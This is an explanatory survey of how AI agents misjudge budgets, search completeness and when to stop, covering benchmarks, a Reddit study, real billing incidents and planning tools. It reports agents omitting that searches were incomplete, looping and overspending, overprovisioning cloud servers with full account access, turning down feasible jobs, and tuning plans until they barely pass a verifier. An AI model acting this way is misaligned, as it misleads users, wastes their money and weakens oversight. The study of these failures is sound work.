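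Checking a random sample of the documents that Sol did not return would have exposed this. About 3.3% of them were matches, so a sample of 1,000 would have contained about 33. Reading the sample would have taken roughly 53,000 of the collection's 15.5 million tokens. The agent would have had to classify the sample carefully, because even a few dozen mistakes would distort the estimate.

Sol and Astra also failed to acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete in 184 of 200 runs. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus said that results might be missing, and in another 27 it mentioned some limitation. This is more honest, but a warning on nearly every answer does little to help a user tell a nearly complete list from a poor one.

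Shopping tasks provide further evidence that agents stop at a plausible result. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. On the hardest tasks, all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs ended on the first of 88 pages of results, with a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best available. A shopper might accept such a product, but an agent that has to find every matching item can't stop when it finds one acceptable result.

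Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement directly in *SeekerGym*. They gave models the summary of a Wikipedia article or of a survey of machine-learning research and asked them to search for the remaining passages. Without hints about the missing sections, the best models found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages and 29.2% of the survey passages. In a separate test, the researchers showed every model the same partial sets of passages and asked what share of the article each set contained.

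Four of the six models made estimates that were less accurate than always guessing the average. Models tended to estimate too high when they had almost nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash often estimated that it had nearly everything when it had very little, while GPT-4o-mini rarely estimated that it had nearly everything, even when it did.

The researchers then used past errors to put a range around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true share 90% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, the range on Wikipedia extended 38 percentage points above and below the estimate. Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop when the bottom of its range reaches the share the user requires. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, the bottom of GPT-OSS-120B's range could never exceed 62%, and a user who needed 95% would never get a signal to stop.

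These models are older than the ones in MExAS. They also saw each passage only once and had no record of how often their searches had returned it, so they lacked the data on overlap that capture–recapture uses. A model with that record might estimate better.

Some developers use repeated results as a signal to stop searching. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) monitors how many new documents each search finds. Searches may stop finding new documents because the agent has found nearly everything or because it keeps asking the same question, so the controller also checks how similar the searches are and whether parts of the question remain unanswered. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) instead has agents write down, before each research step, what would count as enough evidence. This can prevent an agent from lowering its standard once it has a plausible answer, but it doesn't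 show how many items exist.

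## What goes wrong when agents run unattended

When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to stop it if it starts to waste money or repeat itself. If it misjudges how much of a resource it has or needs, the mistake goes uncorrected until the resource runs out, the harness ends the run or somebody sees the bill.

### Three errors and their results

| Error | What the agent gets wrong | Typical results |
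|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic | It overestimates the supply or underestimates the demand | Overruns, half-finished work, late alarms |
| Too cautious | It underestimates the supply or overestimates the demand | Needless stopping, oversized tools, unused allowance |
| No estimate | It never notices that an amount matters | Loops and repeated calls |

Agents notice shortages late because they measure their progress against their own estimates. Suppose an agent has 500,000 tokens for a job that it expects to take 300,000 but that actually takes 900,000. After using 250,000 tokens, it believes it has done 83% of the work, when it has done 28%. It sees no problem until it passes 300,000 and finds the job unfinished, with 200,000 tokens left for 600,000 tokens of work.

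An agent that is too cautious may turn down work it could finish. If it thinks the service in the customer-list example charges $0.005 a request instead of $0.002, it expects a bill of $200 and refuses a job that its $100 would cover. It may also pick too large a tool, such as a rented machine with 64 gigabytes of memory for a job that needs eight. The agent will still finish the job, so the user may never notice the waste. The larger machine also costs more, so overestimating the need for one resource can cause an overrun in another.

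The agent that retried each of 3,200 missing records three times made the third error. It never estimated how many resources the retries would use.

One agent can make several of these errors in the same job. Models tend to underestimate how many tokens a task needs and overestimate how many minutes it will take, so an agent could start a job it doesn't have enough tokens to finish and turn down another it has time for. The agent's behaviour alone often doesn't reveal the error. An agent that stops early may have overestimated the remaining work, or it may have judged correctly that it would run out.

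### When half a job is worse than none

The customer-list agent reaches its eight-hour deadline after 28,800 requests, having spent $57.60 and left 11,200 of the 40,000 records untried. Whether a refusal would have been better for the company depends on what the company can do with the finished part.

If the deadline can move and the agent has saved its progress, stopping does little harm. The records are independent, so a second run can start at record 28,801 and finish in 3 hours and 7 minutes for $22.40. The total is $80, the same as for an uninterrupted run.

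If the agent has not saved its results, the second run has to start from the first record. The remaining $42.40 pays for only 21,200 requests, so the second run stops earlier in the list than the first. The company originally had enough money for the whole job, but the failed run used too much of it.

A half-finished list can also mislead. The service has no entry for about 2,300 of the records the agent tried, and if the agent leaves those blank, they look the same as the 11,200 it never reached. Retrying every blank would take about 13,500 requests and cost $27. If the company sorts its list by sign-up date, the untried records all belong to the newest customers, so someone who takes the list as complete could draw false conclusions about who is buying.

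The damage is greater when the unfinished state doesn't work at all. Suppose the agent is converting customer numbers in a live database to a new format. If it stops at record 28,800, any program that accepts only one format will fail on part of the database. If the agent had refused the task, the company would still have its old numbers, which worked.

Refusing at the start would also have given the company time to make a better plan, such as sending the records in batches. Because the agent started anyway, the company finds out eight hours later that it needed a better plan.

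### When to stop

An agent that is partway through a job should continue if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that it will succeed, V is the value at stake and c is the remaining cost. The money it has already spent doesn't appear in the rule, because stopping won't bring that money back.

Suppose success is worth $40 and the agent would have to spend another $12 to continue. If its true chance of success is 0.2, continuing brings in $8 on average, so it should stop. If it believes the chance is 0.7, it expects $28 and continues, at an average loss of $4. The opposite mistake is more expensive in this example, because an agent that believes its chance is 0.2 when it is really 0.7 stops and gives up an average gain of $16.

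An agent should continue only if its chance of success, p, is above 12/40 = 0.3. Suppose the true chance is 0.2. An agent that estimates 0.05 correctly stops, while one that estimates 0.35 wrongly continues, even though both estimates are off by 0.15.

V is the value that finishing would add to what the agent already has. If the unfinished work is already worth $15 of the $40, V is $25, and the agent should continue only if its chance of finishing is above 0.48. If stopping halfway would leave damage that costs $20 to repair, and finishing would prevent it, V is $60 and a chance above 0.2 is enough.

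The rule treats the $12 as a single payment, but an agent can often spend a little to learn more. Suppose the first $2 would show whether the work will succeed. If the true chance of success is 0.2, the agent always spends the $2 and has a 0.2 chance of going on to spend the other $10 to gain $40. On average it ends up $4 ahead (0.2 × $30 − $2), provided it stops when the first $2 shows that the work will fail.

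The rule can also keep an agent in a loop. Suppose each attempt costs $12 and the agent still believes after every failure that the next attempt has a 0.7 chance of success. Following the rule, it continues every time. If the true chance is 0.2, it will spend $60 on average for a result worth $40. If the chance really were 0.7, three independent attempts would all fail less than 3% of the time, so three failures are a good reason to lower the estimate. The models Lin and colleagues tested were slow to do this.

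### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what users complain about when they hand work to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched the posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. It found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. Three of the categories concern resources and stopping:

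| Category | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running or using resources without meaningful progress | 15.4% |
| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time, computing or money than its progress justifies | 9.1% |
| Premature termination | Stops or postpones the task before it is complete | 4.5% |

Unbounded or idle execution was the most common of the 23 categories. In one case, an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In a case of resource inefficiency, an agent called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have been enough.

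The categories describe what the agent did, not the error that caused it. An agent in a loop may never have accounted for the resources it was using, or it may have predicted that the next attempt would work. Premature termination includes both agents that overestimate the remaining work and agents that stop at an arbitrary point.

The percentages are shares of reported failures, so they do not show how often agents fail. People choose what to post, and a run that cost three times what it should have is easier to notice than a job the agent could have finished but didn't. The posts came mostly from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. In a check of 95 posts, the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures that human readers identified. If it missed failures at different rates across categories, the shares are inaccurate.

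The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the categories. Of the 17 who rated unbounded or idle execution, 11 had experienced it. Across the 23 categories, the number of Reddit reports of a failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with the share of raters who had experienced it. The survey is small, but this result is another reason not to read 15.4% as a failure rate. Participants rated premature termination among the less serious failures, at 2.35 on a scale of 1 to 5.

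Reports about resources and stopping grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month as a share of all failures. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users now give agents larger tasks, which create more opportunities to waste resources. The increase may therefore not mean that agents have become worse at judging amounts.

### Running out halfway through a long task

An experiment can show what happens after an agent uses up an allowance too soon. In *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents looked after a simulated person's insurance, housing, work and family matters for 60 days. Each of the eight simulations contained 24 problems, such as a bill for a premium the person had already paid, that the agent had to discover and deal with before a deadline. Five models each went through every simulation three times in the same harness, for 120 runs in total.

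An agent could inspect at most two new records a day and 46 over the whole run. The harness showed it the remaining allowance every day. Each simulation released 68 to 71 records, so the agent had to choose which ones to inspect. An even pace would have left about 15 inspections for the last 20 days.

In all 120 runs, the agent used up its 46 inspections between day 31 and day 39, so it had none left for problems it could first detect after day 40. For problems from the first 20 days, all five models always obtained the key facts in time. For the late problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro obtained them in 108 of 138 cases, while each of the other four models did so in only 3 to 19 of 138. DeepSeek resolved 61 of its 138 late problems. The other four together resolved 26 of 552, and they lacked the key facts in 97% of their failures.

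The agents could also have gotten those facts from a second tool, which compared two records and could reveal what was in them. It had a separate allowance of one comparison a day and 24 in total. DeepSeek presumably relied on it for the late problems, since its inspections had run out too. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 80 failures, and in 35 of them the agent lacked the key facts. They returned to the saved state of the simulation and found that in 15 of the 35, a comparison would have supplied the facts five to ten days before the deadline. The agents in those runs had 9 to 22 comparisons left, and five had already used the tool to find new facts about other problems.

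Using up the inspections early was not necessarily a mistake. A record opened on day 10 can help solve a problem as well as one opened on day 50, and the agent doesn't know what will arrive later. The late problems also differed from the early ones, so the shortage may not explain the whole drop. But no agent saved any inspections for the last three weeks, which suggests that the agents did not plan for later days. To test this, researchers could tell some agents to save a share of the allowance and compare the results.

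An operator who checked only for errors would also have missed the shortage in most runs. In 88 of the 120, the agent never received an error for exceeding its total allowance of readings or inspections.

Making more tool calls did not help much. Qwen3.8-Max made 12,553 tool calls over its 24 runs and solved 206 problems, while Claude Fable 5.1 made 8,049 and solved 208. About 44% of Qwen's extra calls reported risks or set up reminders. In 33 runs, agents tried to repeat operations they had already completed, and the simulation rejected 106 of these attempts.

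### Bills from real incidents

A large bill can come from a model's misjudgement, a missing limit in the harness, or both. Two questions help separate these causes: whether an agent with accurate estimates would have acted differently, and whether a spending limit would have ended the run.

The clearest misjudgement occurred in May 2026 on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. An agent asked to join so it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the agent mentioned a deadline the following week. Its operator had given it full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider.

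InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits a second and chose to rent five servers that could each handle 22.5, so one had enough bandwidth. It then applied its set-up template several times, which duplicated the equipment. The operator noticed about a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

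The agent overestimated the demand for bandwidth and apparently never considered what repeating the set-up would cost. A spending limit would have reduced the bill, but the agent would still have chosen the wrong servers. An alert based on the bill might not have helped much because AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old. Lan Tian's account also has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, so other members may have added to the cost.

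In another case, an agent had to correct errors in a financial company's accounts. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises the incident from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted empty value. The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. At roughly $3.30 a call, the repair had probably cost more than it was worth after a few dozen calls. It is unclear from the summary whether the agent expected the next attempt to work or never considered the cost. The harness had no spending limit, and at that rate, stopping the agent even ten minutes late would have cost over $8,000.

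The most expensive failure is also the hardest to attribute to a model. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Anthropic's Claude. The job failed after running 860% over budget, which implies a budget of roughly $190,000. According to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), the job was supposed to match author information with product listings, and Amazon didn't notice the overrun for five months. The French article *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude* traces the story to the *Financial Times*, which cited people familiar with an internal meeting on 28 July 2026.

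A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *亚马逊员工让AI写代码误烧1215万元* (2026), adds that the program kept sending requests in a loop with no limit on calls, and that the team had no live cost alerts. The article is a repost that cites only unnamed American media, so these details are less certain. If they are right, the main cause was the missing limit. An ordinary program can call a model in a loop without any model judging whether the money will last. Amazon had a budget, but apparently nothing checked spending against it while the job ran.

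A smaller case involved no clear misjudgement. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that spent $1,000 on tokens over a weekend. Its owner, the head of a software company, had set the agent's account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero. The agent never ran short, because the $1,000 that looked like a limit was only the size of each refill. The owner thought the work was worth an occasional surprise charge of that size.

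| Incident | Cost | Sign of misjudgement by the model | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $6,531 in about a day | Servers far too large, set up several times | No spending limit |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 in under an hour | Kept repeating a failed repair | No ceiling on spending |
| Amazon matching job | $1.8 million, unnoticed for five months | Unclear | Reportedly no call limit or live alerts |
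| Weekend token account | $1,000 | None reported | Account refilled itself |

InfoQ also reports that a small company received a $14,000 bill for a single day, but attackers had run it up with stolen access keys.

All four incidents in the table lacked an effective limit, but this does not show that missing limits cause more trouble than misjudgements. An effective limit stops a misjudging agent before the bill is large enough to be reported. News reports also miss errors of excess caution, because an agent that turns down a job it could have finished runs up no bill to report.

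There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an agent using up a quota that other people depended on. In the closest case, described by Agyemang and colleagues, three of 11 coding agents on one account crashed, but the rate limit may not have been the cause.

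## Supplying limits as data and checking plans outside the model

A spending limit stops a run only after the agent has spent the money. To avoid starting a plan that cannot work, the agent or its harness has to compare what is available with what the plan needs before the first call. Developers can tell the agent how much it has, tell it how much each action usually uses, or have ordinary code make the comparison.

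An agent that knows it has $100 for the customer list also needs to know that each request costs $0.002. It can then work out that the job's 40,000 requests will cost $80, but it may not do the calculation. Code will do it every time if someone supplies the number of requests.

### What current standards include

The Model Context Protocol's draft schema gives each tool a name, a prose description, a definition of its inputs and optional annotations. Four of the annotations are yes/no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with outside systems. The schema has no standard field for a tool's price, rate limit, latency or coverage.

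The hint about repeated calls could even lead to waste, because a harness may treat it as a signal that retrying is safe. Each retry can still cost money, even if it changes nothing further.

A few fields contain amounts. A link to a file can state the file's size in bytes, which a harness can use to estimate how much of the context window it will fill. Providers can also put other data in a free-form field called "_meta", but according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, ready-made clients won't read keys they don't recognize. The post suggests testing new fields there before proposing them as standard, and considering what a client would do differently because of each one. For example, a client could use a price field to reject a plan that costs more than the budget.

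Web standards are closer to covering rate limits. Servers have no standard way to communicate quotas, so *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes two headers that a server can attach to its responses, one for its quota policy and one for the customer's current limit. The proposal, written for the internet standards body IETF, was still a draft in May 2026. Some providers already report the remaining allowance in their own formats, and HiveMind uses these reports to pause agents. The proposal also defines error types for quota problems, which could help a harness tell a per-minute limit from a monthly cap.

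Headers arrive with a response, so an agent has to send at least one request before it can read the limit. A provider could make limits available sooner by publishing them in its API description, the file that lists a web service's functions. OpenAPI, a widely used format for such files, allows custom fields, but like "_meta", they are useful only to software written to recognize them.

### A sample tool record

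The record below describes the job-title service from the customer-list example. The fields under "com.example/limits" are invented for illustration.

```
{
  "name": "find_job_title",
  "description": "Returns a person's job title",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object" },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true },
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/limits": {
      "checkedOn": "2026-12-01",
      "priceUsd": 0.002,
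      "chargedFor": "every request",
      "requestsPerMinute": 60,
      "latencySeconds": { "p50": 0.8, "p95": 2.0 },
      "maxResponseBytes": 1000000,
      "recordsUpdated": { "from": "2019-01-01", "to": "2026-09-30" }
    }
  }
}
```

| Step of the judgement | What the record provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an amount matters | Fields that a harness can check for every job | A harness that checks them |
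| Find the supply | The rate limit and the size limit | The $100 and the eight hours, which the company sets |
| Estimate the demand | The price of each request, including failed ones | The number of requests |
| Convert to the same units | Figures that turn 40,000 requests into $80 and 11 h 7 min | Nothing for money or throughput |
| Compare and leave a margin | A rough idea of how much latency varies | The acceptable chance of being wrong |
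| Act on the answer | Nothing | A decision to proceed, change the plan, ask or stop |

The total time for requests sent one at a time depends on the mean latency, which the record doesn't include. It gives only the median ("p50") and the time within which 95% of calls finish ("p95"). For 40,000 requests, multiplying by the median gives 8 hours 53 minutes and multiplying by p95 gives 22 hours 13 minutes, but neither is the right forecast. The p95 figure is useful for a single call with a deadline, but it is much too high for estimating the total time of thousands of calls.

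The agent can conclude even less from the coverage dates. They indicate that the service may have missed job changes since September 2026, but not how many of the company's 40,000 customers it contains. The agent would still have to test a sample to estimate that.

### Showing the agent what it has left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents do better when they can see their remaining budget. Its Budget Tracker adds a short block of text after every tool result. For a search agent, the block lists how many searches and web page visits have been used and how many of each remain. The harness ends the run when either budget reaches zero.

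The tracker's prompt also advises the agent to run three to five varied searches at once when at least 70% of the budget is left, and a single focused search when between 10% and 30% is left. Below 10%, the prompt tells the agent to avoid the tool that is nearly used up.

The table shows the share of tasks solved with and without the tracker.

| Task and model | Limit | Without tracker | With tracker |
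|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 calls per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 calls per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 calls | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 calls | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 calls | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 calls | 63.0% | 70.0% |

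Without the tracker, the search agent averaged almost as many searches with a limit of 30 (13.8) as with a limit of 100 (14.2). With the tracker and a limit of 10, it was as accurate as the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less.

The largest gain was in software repair, where the agent with the tracker solved 18.6 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent while using about as many calls. The plain agent averaged 46 calls out of 50, so the harness must have cut off many of its runs. The tracker may have helped the agent submit a repair before the cut-off, but Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

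The tracker's gains can't all come from fitting the work into the budget. In customer service, the plain agent averaged fewer than seven calls, so a limit of 50 rarely affected it, yet the tracker still raised its score by about four points. The advice on how to search, or the repeated instruction to make the best use of resources, may have helped as much as the budget figures. The researchers did not test the figures without the advice.

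They also built a larger system, BATS, which revises its plan as the budget falls. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it and decides whether to accept it, continue or start again with a different approach. BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on web search from 12.6% to 24.6% under the same limits. But it cost about $1.10 a question, versus 10 cents for the plain agent, so part of the improvement came from using more of the budget. On a Chinese version of the test, a variant that stopped at the first answer to pass its check reached 37% for about $0.23 a question. Running the plain agent repeatedly and taking the most common answer cost more than twice as much for similar accuracy.

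BATS counts every search as one unit, so the agent never has to compare how much of the budget different searches use. Liu and colleagues note that models often underestimate how much they will use, and leave budget allocation for future work.

Knowing how much of a resource is left also doesn't ensure that an agent uses it well. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and five million tokens to label millions of items, such as product listings. The agents could check their remaining time and tokens whenever they liked. In 31 of 60 runs, the agent did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to train a small model.

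Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that BATS relies on the model to regulate itself. Their method lets code decide which line of inquiry to continue. The model gives each one a value V, and the code chooses among them with probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget left, using whichever of the token and tool budgets has the smaller share. Suppose two lines have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the code picks the better one two-thirds of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, it does so 94% of the time. This makes the search narrower as the budget falls, whether or not the model pays attention to the budget. But the code does not estimate how much finishing would take.

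### When prices in the prompt are not enough

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tool calls with different prices, so the agents had to consider how much a task would require as well as how much budget they had. The researchers used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a test of tool use, and gave each task a budget of 50 units. For each task, they retrieved 20 related tools and assigned each tool a random price between 5 and 50 units per call. An answer counted as solving the task only if the agent had stayed within the budget.

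| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget / solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget / solved |
|---|---|---|
| No information about prices | 34.5% / 19.1% | 24.7% / 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% / 30.9% | 87.6% / 48.5% |
| BATS, with the budget enforced | 100% / 53.0% | 100% / 52.8% |
| INTENT, the researchers' planner | 100% / 63.8% | 100% / 76.0% |

Stating the prices and the remaining budget helped both models, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on almost a third of the tasks. GPT-5 nano overspent less often but solved only 48.5% of the tasks, although a broad search found that about 82% were solvable within the budget.

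One of the failures involved simple arithmetic. A user asked for four kinds of financial data about Google. The agent used 38 of its 50 units on a cash-flow report, and the harness reported that 12 remained. The agent wrote that it would use those 12 to fetch the balance sheet, which required 23, and it ended 11 units over budget. It had been given both numbers, one in the tool's description and the other in the last message, but did not compare them.

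Ordinary code can prevent this error by blocking any call that costs more than the remaining budget. But the agent would still have spent 38 units on one report and had too little left for the balance sheet. INTENT is meant to catch that shortfall before the first purchase.

### How INTENT forecasts the cost of a plan

When the agent proposes a paid call, INTENT simulates the rest of the run. A small language model invents plausible tool results in which every call succeeds, and the agent continues as if they were real. This reveals which tools the agent plans to use, without paying for them. Another small model estimates the chance ρ that each call will give the agent what it wants. If the agent retries until it succeeds, the expected cost of a step with price c is c/ρ, the same formula as for repeated attempts at a task. INTENT accepts the call if the agent can afford it and

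γ × Σ (c/ρ) ≤ remaining budget

In the main tests γ was 0.5, so INTENT accepted plans with a forecast cost of up to twice the budget. Liu and colleagues allow this because the forecast is deliberately pessimistic, since it leaves out what an agent learns from a failed call.

In the Google example, the simulated plan contained the 38-unit report and an income statement for 11 units. INTENT estimated that the report had a 35% chance of success, so its expected cost was about 109 units. Adding the income statement brought the forecast to about 121 units. Half of that, about 60 units, exceeded the budget, so INTENT blocked the call and showed the agent the predicted costs. The agent then proposed a 7-unit tool, which INTENT also blocked because it had a 2% chance of success. INTENT allowed the agent's third choice, which cost 9 units. That report, the income statement and the balance sheet cost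 43 units in total.

The researchers removed parts of the planner to see which ones mattered for GPT-4.1 mini. Assuming that every call would succeed lowered the share of tasks solved from 63.8% to 59.3%. Checking only the next call, with an adjustment for its chance of failure, lowered it to 60.2%. Replacing the predictor with each tool's average success rate in past logs lowered it only slightly, to 62.7%. A provider could publish that average, or a harness could record it, so adding one number to the tool record might give an agent much of the predictor's benefit.

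INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the plain agent with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano, and these tokens did not count towards the 50 units. Both models are small and older, and prices were random and unrelated to quality, so the results may not carry over to a real market, where better data usually costs more.

### Components that share a budget

The agents in these tests each had a budget to themselves. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) examines separate programs that spend from the same budget. One program plans what a traveller will see, another chooses flights, hotels and other bookings, and a third decides what to pack. Each follows its own rules correctly, but attraction tickets and hotel rooms come out of the same budget, so two plans that are each acceptable alone can together exceed it.

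The researchers tested 2,728 requests for 88 trips. All but 88 of the requests had a budget between 70% and 200% of the lowest amount that would work. A plan met the budget if the trip had at least a 90% chance of staying within it.

When the programs ran one after another, 51% of the plans broke a shared limit. That figure includes requests with budgets too small for any plan. Where a workable plan existed, the programs still broke a limit for 20.7% of the requests with a budget. Travellers in an earlier study had usually chosen looser budgets, and with budgets like theirs, the programs would have broken a limit for 5.2% of budgeted requests.

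When the researchers reserved a fixed share of the budget for attractions, between 5% and 30%, the plans still broke a limit for 40% to 53% of the requests with a budget.

### The slack gate

Solving everything together would keep the total within the budget, but it takes more work because the number of combinations multiplies. Dev and colleagues therefore use a check called a slack gate to decide when it is necessary. The gate simulates the cost of the trip in 2,000 scenarios and calculates

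slack = budget − Q₀.₉(total cost)

where Q₀.₉ is the amount that the total stays at or below in 90% of the scenarios. If the slack is zero or more, the programs run one after another, and the gate repeats the check after each decision. If it is negative, a joint solver chooses the attractions and the bookings together. Packing does not spend money, so it can wait.

For a four-day trip to Lisbon with a $2,800 budget, the gate adds up the prices of flights, hotel and attractions in each scenario, then compares the 90th percentile of those totals with the budget. The prices come from a joint cost model, in which a shared demand factor raises or lowers them all together, so a busy week in Lisbon makes both flights and hotels more expensive.

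The gate needed 54% as many calls to the programs as solving every request jointly. It found a plan whenever an exhaustive search over the same options found one, and its plans were almost as good as the best available. It was sometimes too cautious, as 30.5% of the requests where it found a limit at risk would have stayed within every limit without joint planning.

When no plan fits, the system looks for the smallest change in the budget, the length of the trip or the month that would make one possible. An agent could use this to tell the user how much more money the job needs instead of refusing it. When the budget was 5% below the lowest workable amount, the system could offer all three kinds of change in 56% of cases.

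### Why separate bounds do not add up

Suppose that a flight and a hotel each cost $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $200, and that both costs follow a normal distribution. Each has a 90% chance of staying below $1,256. A planner that adds these separate bounds will require $2,513. But the two costs are unlikely to be high at the same time unless they move together perfectly. If their correlation is 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of

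√(200² + 200² + 2 × 0.5 × 200 × 200) = $346

and a 90% chance of staying below $2,444.

| Method | Budget it requires |
|---|---|
| Adding separate 90% bounds | $2,513 |
| One 90% bound on the total, with a correlation of 0.5 | $2,444 |
| One 90% bound on the total, wrongly assuming independent costs | $2,362 |

The planner that adds separate bounds will reject the trip for a traveller with $2,480, even though that is enough. Assuming independence causes the opposite error, giving a traveller with $2,362 a plan that has a 15% chance of going over budget when only 10% is permitted.

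Both errors were large in the travel tests. The planner produced plans for 30% of the requests when it added separate 90% bounds for each type of cost, compared with 60% when it used one bound on the total. When the planner treated the costs as independent, 92% of its plans had more than a 10% chance of overspending.

### Checking the chosen plan on new scenarios

A joint bound can still be too optimistic if the planner uses the same scenarios to choose a plan and to check it. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of overspending, and ten plans each have an 11% chance. In 2,000 random scenarios, each plan has about an 8% chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the ten will appear to meet it, which would lead the planner to choose a plan that exceeds the limit.

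Dev and colleagues found this problem in their first version. Every plan passed the gate's check, but 22% failed when the researchers simulated the costs again. The failure rate was 81% among plans within 0.5% of the budget.

Their solution, certification, tests the chosen plan on 2,000 new scenarios. The plan passes if it goes over budget in at most 177 of them (8.85%), a limit that leaves room for sampling error. With certification, none of the released plans failed the researchers' independent simulation, and the share of requests that received a plan stayed at 60%. Adding a 2% margin to the estimated cost, without certification, worked equally well. Raising the required probability of staying within budget from 90% to 95% did not, because the planner still chose plans that barely passed.

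Certification can't correct a wrong cost model, because the new scenarios come from the same model. When the researchers made the spread of costs 25% wider than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the released plans still met the limit. The added risk to an individual traveller is smaller than that figure suggests. Under a normal distribution, the wider spread would raise a plan's chance of going over budget from 9% to about 14%. Most trips would still stay within budget, but with less than the promised 90% probability. Nobody took the trips, so the study can't show how far the model's prices are from real ones.

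### Language models with the same tools

The researchers then replaced the gate and the joint solver with language models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each handled 260 requests with the same programs as tools. One tool calculated the chance that a plan would exceed the budget, so the models did not have to do the statistics.

| Planner | Valid plan, where a budgeted one existed | Released plans over the money limit | Released plans that broke an itinerary rule | Median time |
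|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack gate and certification | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.4 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 18% | 12% | 77 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 19% | 12% | 84 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61% | 30% | 8% | 278 s |

The researchers also tried a version in which a verifier returned faulty plans for up to three revisions. Across both versions, 15% to 30% of the released plans exceeded the money limit. The verifier did little to prevent overspending because it used the same 2,000 scenarios as the agents' cost tool. An agent could adjust its plan until it narrowly passed on those scenarios, and the verifier would then approve it.

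Of the plans that exceeded the permitted 10% chance of overspending, 96% did so by no more than one percentage point. The agents had therefore used the cost estimates but left no margin for error in them.

The results also come close to the threshold test described earlier. When the budget was 10% below the lowest workable amount, the agents correctly answered 95% of the time that no plan existed. The number of plans they released implies that they offered one for at least about 95% of the requests that could be met, though some of those requests had budgets well above the threshold or no budget. These models are evidently good at deciding whether to go ahead when a tool calculates the demand. Earlier tests in which agents ignored their budgets mostly used older models and did not provide such a tool.

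Applying certification to the agents' plans removed the overruns but left valid plans for only 32% to 41% of the requests with a workable budget. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because the researchers applied the stricter test afterwards, so the agents could not revise plans that failed. The test also rejected between 47 and 66 plans per agent that met the 10% limit. The lowest workable budget was also the lowest at which the joint solver could find a certified plan, so the system's own 100% partly results from how the researchers set the budgets.

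### Stale, missing and self-serving data

Code can compare supply with demand only if it has the numbers, and it often won't have them. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that many servers leave out even the existing yes/no hints. When a hint is missing, a client can assume the worst, for example that the tool may destroy data. It can't do the same for a missing price, because the worst case has no upper limit. A harness could refuse to use unpriced tools or make a few trial calls under a small spending cap.

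Providers also have a reason to make their tools look good. To attract agents, a company may publish its fastest latency or its coverage in its best country. According to the protocol's documentation, clients should not base decisions on annotations from servers they don't trust. The blog adds that a field that is useful only if it is true should be a contract enforced by other software, not a hint. Price is such a field. A provider could accept a maximum charge with each request, which would protect the agent's budget even if the published price were wrong.

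A harness can check many of the claims itself by logging what each call cost, how long it took and whether it worked. It can then replace the published figures with its own. This takes time and money, especially for coverage.

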